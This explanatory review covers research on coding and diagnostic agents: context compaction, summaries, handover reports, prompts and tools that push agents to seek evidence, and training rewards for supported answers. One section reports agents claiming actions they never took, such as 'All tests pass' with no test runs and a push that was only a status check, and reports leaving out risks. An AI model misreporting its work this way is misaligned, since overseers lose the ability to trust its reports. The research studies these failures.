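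Summaries also made some runs longer. With thinking off, Gemini averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with dropped outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop, but they didn't test this.

The best settings depend on the scaffold. In OpenHands, another coding scaffold, keeping only the last ten outputs made results much worse. This simple method matched summaries only after the researchers adjusted the number of outputs it kept.

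### What a larger comparison found

These models are now old, but Satish and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 on three newer models with downloadable weights, using nearly 35,000 runs. The table shows the share of runs that solved the problem, on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems with three attempts at each.

| What the scaffold did | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
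|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the full history | 53.0% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| Deleted the oldest messages | 44.3% | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| Cleared old outputs once the history reached a set length | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% |
| Cleared old outputs after every step | 51.3% | 38.7% | 41.3% |
| Summarized the whole history | 42.0% | 52.7% | 28.3% |

Summarizing everything lowered Qwen's score by 11 points and GLM's by almost 13 but barely affected Devstral's. Clearing outputs after every step lowered Devstral's score by 17 points and hardly affected the others, so a developer can't choose a method based on another model's results.

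Two changes raised the success rates of all three models when the scaffold used structured summaries, which have set headings. Keeping recent steps in their original wording added 7 to 9 points, and clearing old tool outputs before summarizing added 8 to 10.

An agent may also solve different problems even when its total stays similar. With its full history, Qwen solved 53 of the 100 problems in at least two of three attempts. With compressed history, it lost 6 to 14 of those and gained 2 to 7 others, depending on the method. Some of this change is probably due to chance, since an agent's results vary between attempts.

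Compression did more harm on Terminal-Bench, where 11 of 12 methods lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent repairing a repository can recover what it needs from the code and its own edits, while command-line tasks depend more on earlier outputs.

### Do agents go back to the original?

CliffCompaction, Nguyen and colleagues' method, relies on agents looking things up again. It deletes tool outputs longer than 500 characters and cuts the agent's reasoning at each step to 300 characters, but it never rewrites anything. It keeps a short form of each tool call, including the file or path, so the agent can repeat the call if it needs the output.

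Agents using Kimi K2.7, a 2026 model from Moonshot, reread files less often when earlier outputs were summarized than when they were dropped. Summaries added an average of 2.35 rereads, compared with 3.80 to 5.04 for methods that dropped outputs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that agents treat a mostly correct summary as complete and don't return to the files. But agents may also reread less because the summary already contains what they need.

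The success rates only partly support their argument. On Terminal-Bench 2 with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the earlier Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks with CliffCompaction and 55.5% with summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.7 solved 71.3% with CliffCompaction and 70.3% with summaries, a difference too small to mean much.

*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) examined nine transcripts of coding sessions and found 61 rereads, 24 of which fetched material that the agent had read before a compaction. The paper treats these rereads as waste, but they also show that agents sometimes go back for what they have lost.

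An agent can usually reread a file, but it may not be able to reproduce an old search result or the state of a program before a change. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a scaffold that saves the exact text it removes from the agent's context. The agent sees a short summary instead, along with the path of the saved file, which it can open or search like any other file. The file contains only what the agent originally saw, so it doesn't include any output that a tool cut off.

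An agent can still succeed when its summary leaves out evidence it needs. In a case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), an agent had searched for 145 rounds and considered about fifty critics without finding a candidate answer. The article it needed had appeared in its search results in round 22, but the agent had never opened it. New attempts then started from twelve different summaries of this history. Eleven of the summaries left out the article, but agents starting from ten of those eleven still found the answer, in 9 to 30 actions.

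In the remaining summary, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the article and an earlier clue and marked the connection between them as unconfirmed. The next agent confirmed it in three actions. Writing the summary gave the model a second look at evidence that the first agent had passed over. This single case shows that a summary can lead an agent to an unopened source as well as away from one.

### When the summary goes unused

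In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents that learn from earlier tasks relied on the full record and neglected the summary, the reverse of the problem described so far. These agents keep the same weights, but they store material from past tasks and read some of it before a new one. The material may be raw histories of successful runs or condensed lessons, such as general advice drawn from successes and failures.

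The researchers altered the histories and the lessons separately and checked whether the agent's performance changed. They emptied the histories, shuffled their steps or replaced them with histories of unrelated tasks. They emptied the lessons, garbled them or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. The tests covered four agent designs and models including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

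On most tasks, agents did much worse with empty or irrelevant histories, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The result was similar in ReasoningBank, a design that stores only lessons, so the presence of histories can't fully explain why damaging the lessons had so little effect. When ReasoningBank used Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing all the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing them with symbols had little effect. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text in that part of the prompt, whatever the text was.

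Zhao and colleagues give three reasons. Many lessons are too vague to guide an action or don't fit the current task. The models also give more weight to the current run than to stored advice, according to a method that estimates how much each part of the prompt affects the output. And on some tasks the model already knows enough. For example, on 100 questions about Wikipedia from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B got 62 right with intact material and 63 to 65 with the damaged versions.

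This complicates the idea that agents prefer summaries. In this experiment, the scaffold put both kinds of text in the prompt, so the agent didn't have to open anything, and it made more use of the longer, more specific text. In the *Meta-Harness* comparison, the agent also did barely better with scores and summaries than with scores alone.

The result may not carry over to compaction. A lesson comes from a different task, and an agent can sensibly ignore advice that is garbled or irrelevant. But after a compaction, the summary may be the agent's only record of what it has done, so ignoring it would mean starting again.

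### Keeping excerpts instead of summaries

One alternative is to keep selected passages in their original wording. In *EMBER*, Li, Banerjee and Che (2026) trained a model to do this while reading a long history, before it receives any questions. The model stores each excerpt with retrieval keys, such as the names involved and the kind of question the excerpt might answer, so that a later search can find it.

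The main test used 500 questions about long chat histories. Most methods could keep only 8,192 tokens of the original text and couldn't return to the rest. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

| What the system kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.116 |
| Excerpts chosen by a simple rule | 0.176 |
| Excerpts chosen by EMBER | 0.302 |
| Excerpts known in advance to contain the evidence | 0.450 |
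| The full history, with ordinary search | 0.365 |
| The full history, with summaries and search | 0.454 |

EMBER beat the next best method with the same limit by 0.125. Part of its advantage over summaries comes from training, so the simple rule gives a fairer comparison between excerpts and summaries. With that rule, excerpts still beat summaries by 0.06.

The retrieval keys mattered almost as much as the choice of excerpts. Without them, EMBER kept nearly as much of the needed evidence (30%, down from 32%), but the share that reached the model answering the question fell from 31% to 22%, because excerpts with poor cues are easy to miss even in the agent's own memory. Even at its best, EMBER lost about two-thirds of the evidence, which is why searching the full history still worked better.

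Exact wording matters most when a small qualification changes the meaning. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a user asks for type hints "everywhere". Type hints are labels that state what kind of data a piece of code expects. The summary records that the user prefers a consistent style with type hints, but it omits "everywhere" and so loses the scope of the request.

Summaries do better than full transcripts when the useful fact has to be worked out. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) compared using condensed notes with searching the transcript. The notes scored 25.5 points higher on questions that required calculations with dates, because the system had worked out the dates when it stored them. Searching the transcript did better on questions about what somebody had said.

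### The reports agents write for others

When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes a short report, which may be all that its user or another agent reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, mostly in Claude Code. In the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, the agents reported an average of 9.4% of their actions.

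That figure sounds worse than it is, because it measures how much a report leaves out, not whether the report is honest or leaves out anything important. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so the four claims in the median report could cover at most 7% of the 59 actions in the median session. An agent that truthfully wrote "I updated all the tests" would get credit for one edit even if it had made twenty.

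The researchers also checked how often the log supported the claims. Simple rules settled some cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the rest. To test the model's judgments, the researchers judged 99 of its cases by hand without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the model on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judged 66 of these claims to be supported, while they found support for 36.

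Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion about how often reports contain unsupported claims, although their software put the rate at 35.3%. They can't estimate the rate from the hand check either, because they chose its 99 claims to cover each type of verdict, not to represent all reports. They keep the one-in-eleven figure because a model that is too generous would make reports look more complete than they are.

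In individual cases, however, agents have reported actions they never took. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained no test runs, only file reads and text searches of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository when it had only checked their status.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what a reader can learn from a report. They generated 4,799 questions about 37 coding runs, on topics such as failures, decisions and remaining risks. A model then answered the same questions from different views of each run.

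| What the model read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The questions came from the full record, so some concern details that no reader would need. But the gap was almost as large, at 36 points, on a sample of questions that two models both rated as relevant to supervising the work. In one run, the agent discovered that a password change could crash a website for some users on their other devices, but a reader could not have learned this from its progress reports.

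More often, the agent mentioned something but gave too little detail. By two human annotators' counts, this accounted for 55% and 59% of the missing information. Adding the evidence for an omitted point raised readers' scores on questions about it by 19 points, but only mentioning the point didn't help. When a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, readers answered 75% of the questions correctly, up from 67%.

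### What a handover should keep

A good handover should tell the next reader where each claim came from and whether anyone checked it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if there was no such action. For the exchange-rate fault on the dashboard, a handover might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Checked? |
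|---|---|---|
| The exchange-rate table uses the previous day's rates | Saved query result, step 12 | Yes, against the bank's published rates |
| Correcting the date restores the revenue figure | Saved output of the rebuild, step 19 | Yes, for one day |
| Earlier months have the same error | None | No |

The third row is easy to leave out of an ordinary report, but the next agent can use it to decide what to investigate. The sources let that agent check the other two rows without repeating the whole investigation.

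*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to save the raw trace, which is the original record of a run, and to note which compression method produced each shortened history. If a run fails after its history is shortened, developers can then check whether the summary left out something that mattered, and rebuild it from the original with a better rule.

A handover can also go out of date. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, the scaffold attached notes to particular files and warned the agent if a file had changed since the agent wrote the note. In one session, the agent saw this warning after a compaction and replaced the old note. An ordinary summary would have given it the outdated information without warning it.

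## Which prompts, tools and settings make agents look further?

Developers can change an agent's prompt, tools and settings without retraining the model. Some of these changes have led agents to open sources they would otherwise have skipped, but the effects vary widely between models, and few of the experiments measured the extra cost.

### Telling the agent about a source

In DataTrace's synthetic data warehouse, agents almost never opened the incident tracker under the standard prompt. Kwok and colleagues wrote a new prompt that drew attention to the tracker and required the agent to trace the fault upstream before answering.

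| Model | Prompt | Opened an incident report | Correct diagnosis | Mean evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Standard | 0% | 0% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | New | 24% | 14% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | Standard | 0% | 46% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | New | 100% | 71% | 0.85 |

GPT-5-mini followed the new prompt in every run, and its accuracy rose by 25 points. GPT-4o-mini still didn't open the tracker in about three-quarters of its runs, so telling a weaker model about a source doesn't ensure that the model will check it.

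The prompt both advertised the tracker and required the agent to trace links between tables, so the gain can't be credited to the tracker alone. GPT-5-mini had already traced links in every run of an earlier warehouse test, which suggests that the requirement added little. But it could have made the agent follow the links further, which would fit the rise in evidence recall. Separating the two effects would take two more prompts, one that only advertises the tracker and one that only requires tracing.

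The test also covered only one project, and its tracker contained strong clues. Kwok and colleagues don't give the number of runs or the cost with these results. In a workspace where most reports are out of date or wrong, the same prompt could mislead an agent.

### Telling the agent to explore

A developer who doesn't know which source matters can only give the agent general advice. Engländer and colleagues tested several versions of this advice with gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, with and without the solution planted in the agent's folder.

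| Prompt | Success on ordinary tasks | Success with a planted solution | Interacted with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40.0% | 48.5% | 23.1% |
| Explore first | 41.4% | 52.5% | 29.3% |
| Explore first and be curious | 42.4% | 52.6% | 30.1% |
| Explore first and reflect after each step | 42.9% | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Explore first and investigate every file found | 44.5% | 55.9% | 37.1% |

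The most specific instruction, to investigate every file, worked best. Telling the agent to be curious barely changed how often it touched the planted solution, while telling it to investigate every file raised that rate by almost 8 points over the plain exploration prompt. The same instruction also gave the highest success rate on the ordinary tasks, which had no planted solution.

The plain exploration prompt raised success on ordinary tasks by 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 1.9 on AppWorld and 4.4 on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 2.6. The gains are small, but the prompt is only a sentence or two long. However, the comparison doesn't include the tokens used for the extra exploration.

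Timing also seems to matter. In another test, software detected when the planted file first appeared in the agent's output, then sent a message asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. The message didn't name the file, but the interaction rate rose from 37.1% to 53.3%, and success from 55.9% to 60.0%. A working scaffold couldn't copy this directly, because it couldn't identify which observation mattered. It could send the same message at regular intervals, but the prompt to reflect after each step had much less effect.

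### Giving the model more time to reason

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. Engländer and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels and measured how often it interacted with the planted solution after discovering it.

| Reasoning effort | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.7% | 2% | 0% |
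| Medium | 36.7% | 6% | 0% |
| High | 45.7% | 18% | under 1% |

On the first two benchmarks, more reasoning made the agent much more likely to use what it had found. On AppWorld, the agent still ignored a command that offered the complete solution, even though the extra reasoning raised its success rate on ordinary tasks from 3% at low effort to 41% at high effort.

One possible reason is that only the Terminal-Bench prompt tells the agent to investigate what it finds. Extra reasoning might help a model follow an instruction to investigate without making it investigate on its own. Running AppWorld at all three levels with an instruction to try unfamiliar commands would test this.

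Making the model's choices more random, by testing five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, had almost no effect on interaction rates on Terminal-Bench. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning from its context had a small effect at most. The interaction rate was 40.4% without that reasoning and 35.8% with it.

High effort takes more time as well as more tokens. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program appeared frozen. Users then complained that the agent had become worse, and Anthropic later acknowledged that the change was a mistake. But lower effort may not explain all the complaints. According to LeadDev, a bug introduced on March 26 repeatedly discarded the agent's reasoning during a session, and a prompt introduced on April 16 limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls. That limit measurably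 reduced coding quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

Setting the effort to high doesn't guarantee that a model will reason at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 came with "adaptive thinking", which Fortune (2026) describes as letting the model decide how much reasoning a task needs. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, examined five transcripts from a user who had chosen high effort. He wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up details, including a software version and a list of packages. An agent can usually look up details like these. The model was correct on the turns with deep reasoning. As a temporary fix, Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning. Five transcripts from one user can't show how common the problem was, or whether reasoning would have led the agent to check.

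### Adding a file editor

A better tool can make an agent more successful but less attentive. Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file editor. They tested them on SWE-bench Verified with the solution planted, using two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Terminus (the standard scaffold for Terminal-Bench). The version of Command A they tested had been fine-tuned on software tasks using only the command line.

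| Model and scaffold | Success without editor | Success with editor | Used the discovered solution without editor | Used it with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 46.9% | 50.9% | 18% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 12.0% | 48.6% | 18% | 9% |
| Command A, Terminus | 42.7% | 44.6% | 23% | 20% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 25.2% | 35.2% | 12% | 6% |

With the editor, every combination solved more problems and made less use of the solution it had discovered. Interaction roughly halved in SWE-agent but fell less in Terminus.

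Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with an editing tool starts editing without first examining its surroundings. Agents that did use the solution began using it at about the same point in the run, at a median of step 15 without the editor and step 18 with it. The editor therefore seems to prevent the agent from looking rather than delay it. Command A hadn't used the editor during its fine-tuning on software tasks, so the researchers suspect that the habit comes from its original training.

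A simpler explanation is that an agent with an easy way to edit files needs less help, so it may have less reason to open a file that offers some. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by giving the agent an equally capable editor with an unfamiliar name and format. This change should make the agent examine its surroundings more if it has learned a habit tied to the familiar tool, but should make no difference if it simply needs less help.

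Another test would withhold the editor until the agent had read the files in its folder. If the conjecture is right, this should restore the higher interaction rate and keep the gain in success. Removing the editor altogether would be a poor remedy, because gpt-oss-120b could solve very little in SWE-agent without it.

### Letting the agent choose its next query

The scaffold also determines how freely an agent can investigate. The nine frameworks in *Beyond Fault Localization* range from fixed procedures to open-ended investigation. The table shows seven of them, all running on Qwen3.5-Plus.

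| Framework | How it investigates | Correct service | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpsAgent | Reasons over features extracted in advance, with no queries of its own | 45.8% | $0.01 |
| GoS | Fixes its hypotheses at the start and retrieves evidence at most three times | 48.2% | $0.01 |
| RCLAgent V2 | Assigns a separate subagent to each part of a trace | 53.4% | $0.13 |
| TaskWeaver | Follows a fixed plan | 65.2% | $0.09 |
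| AIQ | Chooses new queries as evidence comes in | 77.6% | $0.19 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Chooses new queries as evidence comes in | 79.2% | $0.21 |
| Claude Code | Chooses new queries as evidence comes in | 79.6% | $0.18 |

The three frameworks that let the agent react to what it finds were the most accurate and the most expensive. They were designed for general research or coding, yet they beat all the frameworks designed for diagnosing faults. But the frameworks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from letting the agent react.

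Running more queries isn't enough to get the right answer. RCLAgent V2 averaged 140 rounds of queries per fault, about three times as many as ThinkDepth.ai, but was right far less often. Each of its subagents checks one part of a trace in isolation, so what one finds doesn't guide where the others look.

### Adding checks to a diagnosis

The same researchers turned their list of common failures into DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that developers can add to an existing framework. It intervenes at three points:

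1. Before the investigation, it gives the agent a checklist of evidence that agents often skip or misread.
2. Before the first query, it gives the agent a profile of what the data contain, so that the agent knows which kinds of evidence are available.
3. When the agent drafts a diagnosis, it requires the agent to reconcile the answer with the evidence it has gathered.

None of these steps reveals anything about the answer. The profile resembles the general overview that Iakovlev and colleagues proposed for incident logs, but here the researchers measured the profile's effect.

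The checks came from one benchmark and were tested on two others without changing the rules. Accuracy rose in all fourteen combinations of benchmark, framework and model, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. The smallest gain was only two of 57 incidents. The largest was for a framework called mABC, whose accuracy started at 3.5%. In the slow-disk case, which the agent had blamed on a noisy advertising service, the agent with DiagGuard went on to inspect the storage machines and found the fault.

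The researchers ran ThinkDepth.ai with Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro five times on each of 400 incidents to see what each part contributed. In the table, "checks" means the checklist and the final review.

| Version | Correct | Tokens per incident | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 43.5% | 177,000 | $0.09 |
| Data profile only | 48.0% | 212,000 | $0.10 |
| Checks only | 47.6% | 344,000 | $0.17 |
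| Both | 52.5% | 319,000 | $0.16 |

The profile was much better value than the checks. It added 4.5 points for about a cent, while the checks alone added 4.1 points and nearly doubled the cost. The agent used fewer tokens with both than with the checks alone, perhaps because the profile helped it find what the checklist required.

DiagGuard helped agents gather evidence more than it helped them interpret it. On the 57 incidents, agents blamed a connection between services without examining it in 57.3% of runs without DiagGuard and 44.7% with it. They gave up on a source after a failed query in 15.1% of runs without it and 4.7% with it. But they confused the calling service's side with the called service's side about as often as before (11.8% without DiagGuard and 13.6% with it).

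### Asking the question that separates the causes

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) has the agent look for evidence that distinguishes between the causes it is considering, whereas a checklist covers the evidence that agents commonly miss, whatever the fault. The agent diagnoses mechanical, electrical and hydraulic problems by questioning the user, so its evidence is the user's answers rather than files or logs.

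One part of the system interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis. A second part keeps a list of possible causes and adjusts their weights after each informative answer. A third part looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause. If the first two parts disagree, or if they agree but a rival cause is still untested, the system asks a question whose answer should depend on which cause is correct.

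Suppose a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the possible causes are a faulty pressure switch and a worn starting capacitor. The agent can ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when this happens. A hum counts against the switch, because it means power is reaching the motor. But it doesn't prove the capacitor is at fault, since a mechanical obstruction could also make the motor hum without turning.

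Marozzo and Liò tested the system on 100 cases from technical forums, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same model also played the user, without seeing the solution, and graded the diagnoses from 0 to 100. A score of about 50 means the agent identified only the right general area, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Questions asked | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 67.3 |
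| Reason, then answer | 0 | 67.5 |
| Ask up to five questions | 5.0 | 72.3 |
| Reason and ask questions as needed | 3.7 | 72.8 |
| The investigator | 5.2 | 79.2 |

The investigator scored almost 7 points higher than the five-question method while asking roughly the same number of questions, so the number of questions doesn't explain its lead. Its confidence interval overlaps with those of the two simpler questioning methods. However, it also beat the method that asks as needed when Marozzo and Liò replaced the model with GPT-5.6 Terra (75.4 against 69.2) or Claude Sonnet 5 (76.1 against 68.4).

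Searching for contrary evidence contributed more than updating the weights. The score fell to 74.0 without the search and to 78.5 without the updates. An agent may therefore get much of the benefit of the value-of-information formula by asking what would change its mind, even if it never calculates a probability.

In a trial, ten technically trained people rated the investigator highest for overall preference but lowest for time efficiency, at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for answering immediately. An agent that reads logs wouldn't try a user's patience in the same way, and the experiment didn't test whether the method helps an agent choose between logs.

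### Requiring the agent to read before it edits

Some developers tell coding agents to read the relevant code before changing it, or divide the work so that reading comes first. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a "scout-then-edit" pattern, in which a cheap, fast model reads the repository and searches for relevant code, then hands over to a stronger model for the edit. The stronger model receives the whole conversation, so it can see the code that the first model opened instead of relying on a report.

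Sen's agent solved 62.2% of Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 58% for Claude Code. The two systems differ in their prompts, tools and much else, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of scouting or of any single rule.

The closest measurement of a rule about reading before acting comes from the instruction to investigate every file. It raised ordinary success on Terminal-Bench by 3.1 points over the plain exploration prompt, but gpt-oss-120b often did not follow it. A scaffold could enforce such a rule by rejecting an edit until the agent has opened certain files.

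Anyone who makes agents read files before acting must decide which files to require. A rule that the agent must read the file it is about to edit would prevent careless overwriting, but it wouldn't correct a wrong diagnosis. In the exchange-rate example, an agent that blames the dashboard's query could read that query, satisfy the rule and still edit the wrong thing. It would need a rule that sends it to the tables supplying the query.

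### What extra reading costs

A change is worthwhile if the extra correct answers are worth more than it costs. In the test on 400 incidents, DiagGuard cost an extra $0.07 per incident and raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by 9 percentage points. It pays for itself if a correct diagnosis is worth at least 0.07/0.09 = $0.78 more than a wrong one. That would be true of almost any real outage, but might not be true of minor alerts. An agent that sorts thousands of those could use the data profile alone, which breaks even at about $0.22.

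This calculation leaves out delay and treats the gain as an average. Extra reading helps only if it reaches evidence the agent lacks. *Beyond Fault Localization* found that runs ending in wrong diagnoses were longer, which suggests that a scaffold that simply tells a struggling agent to continue may produce more of the same queries.

An agent can also run out of steps before it answers. Kwok and colleagues found that agents often submitted no diagnosis under a tight step limit, but with 35 steps they failed to submit one in at most 4% of runs. A developer who tells an agent to open more sources may also need to raise the agent's step limit.

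## Can training make agents seek evidence before acting?

Naming a neglected source in the prompt takes less work than training, but the developer has to know which source to name and the model has to follow the instruction. Training changes the model's weights, so a habit of checking evidence could carry over to tasks the developer didn't anticipate when writing the prompt.

Developers often train agents by rewarding correct answers. In the exchange-rate example, suppose one run opens all three tables on the evidence path, while another opens only the revenue table and guesses. If both name the right table, they receive the same reward, so the training does not directly favor investigating over guessing.

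In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small search agents built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for anything else. After training, 23% of the 3-billion-parameter agent's runs still contained an obvious flaw, such as no search, a repeated query or a malformed one. The flawed runs ended in a correct answer 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, though harder questions may explain part of the difference.

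### Three ways to train an agent

In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good runs and train the model to reproduce them. In preference training, they train the model to be more likely to produce the better run in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one. With both methods, the model usually learns from a fixed collection of runs.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself and software scores the results. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the software compares them:

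advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

### A reward that counts the evidence

Kwok and colleagues used GRPO with twelve attempts per task and this reward:

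reward = C × (w_c + w_g × evidence recall) − w_d × D

C is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the agent blames a planted false lead and 0 otherwise. The weights w_c, w_g and w_d set how much each part counts. The paper doesn't give their values, so this example uses 1 for both w_c and w_g.

The run that opened all three tables has a recall of 1 and earns 1 + 1 = 2. The run that opened only the revenue table has a recall of 1/3 and earns 1 + 1/3 = 1.33. If the group contains only these two runs, the average is 1.67, so the first run has an advantage of +1 and the second −1. If the reward were for correctness alone, both runs would earn 1 and the model would learn nothing from them.

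The result changes if the group also contains two wrong answers that don't blame a false lead.

| Attempt | Reward for correctness alone | Advantage | Reward with evidence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, opened all three tables | 1 | +1.00 | 2 | +1.35 |
| Correct, opened one table | 1 | +1.00 | 1.33 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |

The guess now has a positive advantage even with the evidence reward, because it scores higher than the wrong answers. The reward therefore discourages guessing most strongly on tasks that the model usually gets right, sometimes by investigating and sometimes by guessing.

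### Imitating good runs produced more guesses

A developer who collects successful runs for imitation will also collect some correct guesses. In a pilot by Kwok and colleagues, 27% to 33% of the correct runs from three GPT models were unsupported. Kwok and colleagues avoided this problem in their imitation experiment by constructing the demonstrations themselves. In each one, the agent inspected the evidence path and ruled out the false leads before giving the correct diagnosis.

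They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model from 2025, on demonstrations from two sets of tasks. One set covered faults that the model tended to diagnose correctly but without support, and the other covered faults that it tended to misdiagnose. They then added preference training on 96 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair gave the same correct diagnosis, but the preferred run followed the evidence path, while the rejected run submitted the diagnosis directly.

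The table shows the results on about 180 new runs for each version, with the same recall threshold of 0.5 for a supported answer.

| Training | Correct | Correct and supported | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| Imitation on guess-prone faults | 34.1% | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| Imitation on difficult faults | 33.9% | 23.9% | 29.5% |
| Imitation on guess-prone faults, then pairs | 27.5% | 15.7% | 42.9% |
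| Imitation on difficult faults, then pairs | 28.3% | 17.2% | 39.2% |

Imitation on the guess-prone faults raised accuracy by 11 points, but almost the whole gain came from unsupported answers, while supported correct answers stayed at about 21% of runs. Average evidence recall across all the runs did not reveal this, because it rose slightly, from 0.834 to 0.840.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the short demonstrations taught the model to answer decisively and avoid false leads, but not to gather evidence again on a new task. The share of runs that blamed a false lead fell from 7.2% to about 1% or less.

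Training on the preference pairs didn't undo the earlier harm. The unsupported rate rose slightly with both sets of tasks, though neither change was statistically significant. A likely problem is that the preferred run in each pair was also longer and used more tools, so the model could have learned to prefer those features without learning which evidence mattered.

### Learning from its own attempts

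Reinforcement learning with the evidence reward worked better. Kwok and colleagues ran two rounds of GRPO on the same model and tested it on a separate set of about 500 runs.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| Correct and supported | 24.4% | 34.7% |
| Mean evidence recall | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Unsupported rate | 16.3% | 5.4% |

The unsupported rate fell by 10.9 points (95% confidence interval: 4.3 to 17.9 points). Supported correct answers increased by more than correct answers overall, the opposite of what happened with imitation.

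This comparison also included a model trained by imitation, but its figures can't be right because the share of runs with unsupported correct answers (20.0%) is higher than the share with correct answers of any kind (17.1%). The 180-run experiment is the better evidence on imitation.

The evidence term accounts for only part of the improvement. On faults caused by a renamed column, the untrained model had an unsupported rate of 62.2%. GRPO with a reward for correctness alone reduced it to 29.2%, and adding the evidence term reduced it further to 20.8%. Rewarding correct answers therefore produced about four-fifths of the total reduction.

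Rewarding correctness can indirectly teach agents to seek evidence if attempts that trace the fault are right more often than attempts that guess. *InfoAgent* (2025) offers some support from web search. It added a bonus for finding the key entities in a question, but suggests that the reward for correct answers was already enough to teach most of the necessary skills because the training questions were fairly simple.

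The DataTrace training also carried over to new databases. Kwok and colleagues tested renamed-column faults in two data pipelines that the model hadn't trained on. The unsupported rate fell from 72% to 38% in one and from 77% to 61% in the other, where most of the trained model's correct answers were still unsupported. The untrained model was already right 85% and 95% of the time, and training raised both figures to at least 99%.

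### Why the gains were uneven

GRPO can't reward a supported answer over a guess unless the model produces both in the same group of attempts. When Kwok and colleagues selected faults for their difficulty, all 60 correct answers were supported, and none of the 36 groups contained a guess. When they used renamed columns instead, 12 of 36 groups contained both a supported answer and a guess.

Qwen2.5-14B, an older and smaller model, could diagnose renamed columns but almost always guessed without opening enough evidence. Two rounds of GRPO barely changed its unsupported rate, from 27.6% to 26.3%. Qwen3-8B didn't improve either. A few demonstrations of opening enough evidence before acting could help such models, but imitation training had raised Qwen3-8B's unsupported rate from 13% to 28%.

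In another experiment, longer training didn't steadily lower the unsupported rate. After each round, a program chose new tasks to match the faults on which the current model tended to guess. Averaged over three training runs, the unsupported rate was 51% for the untrained model, then 19%, 48%, 35%, 30% and 33% over the next five rounds. The three runs sometimes differed widely.

Kwok and colleagues also tried keeping a newly trained model only if it was rated higher for supported correct answers. Across three training runs, this reduced the average unsupported rate from 33% to 11%, though in one run it rose from 16% to 17%.

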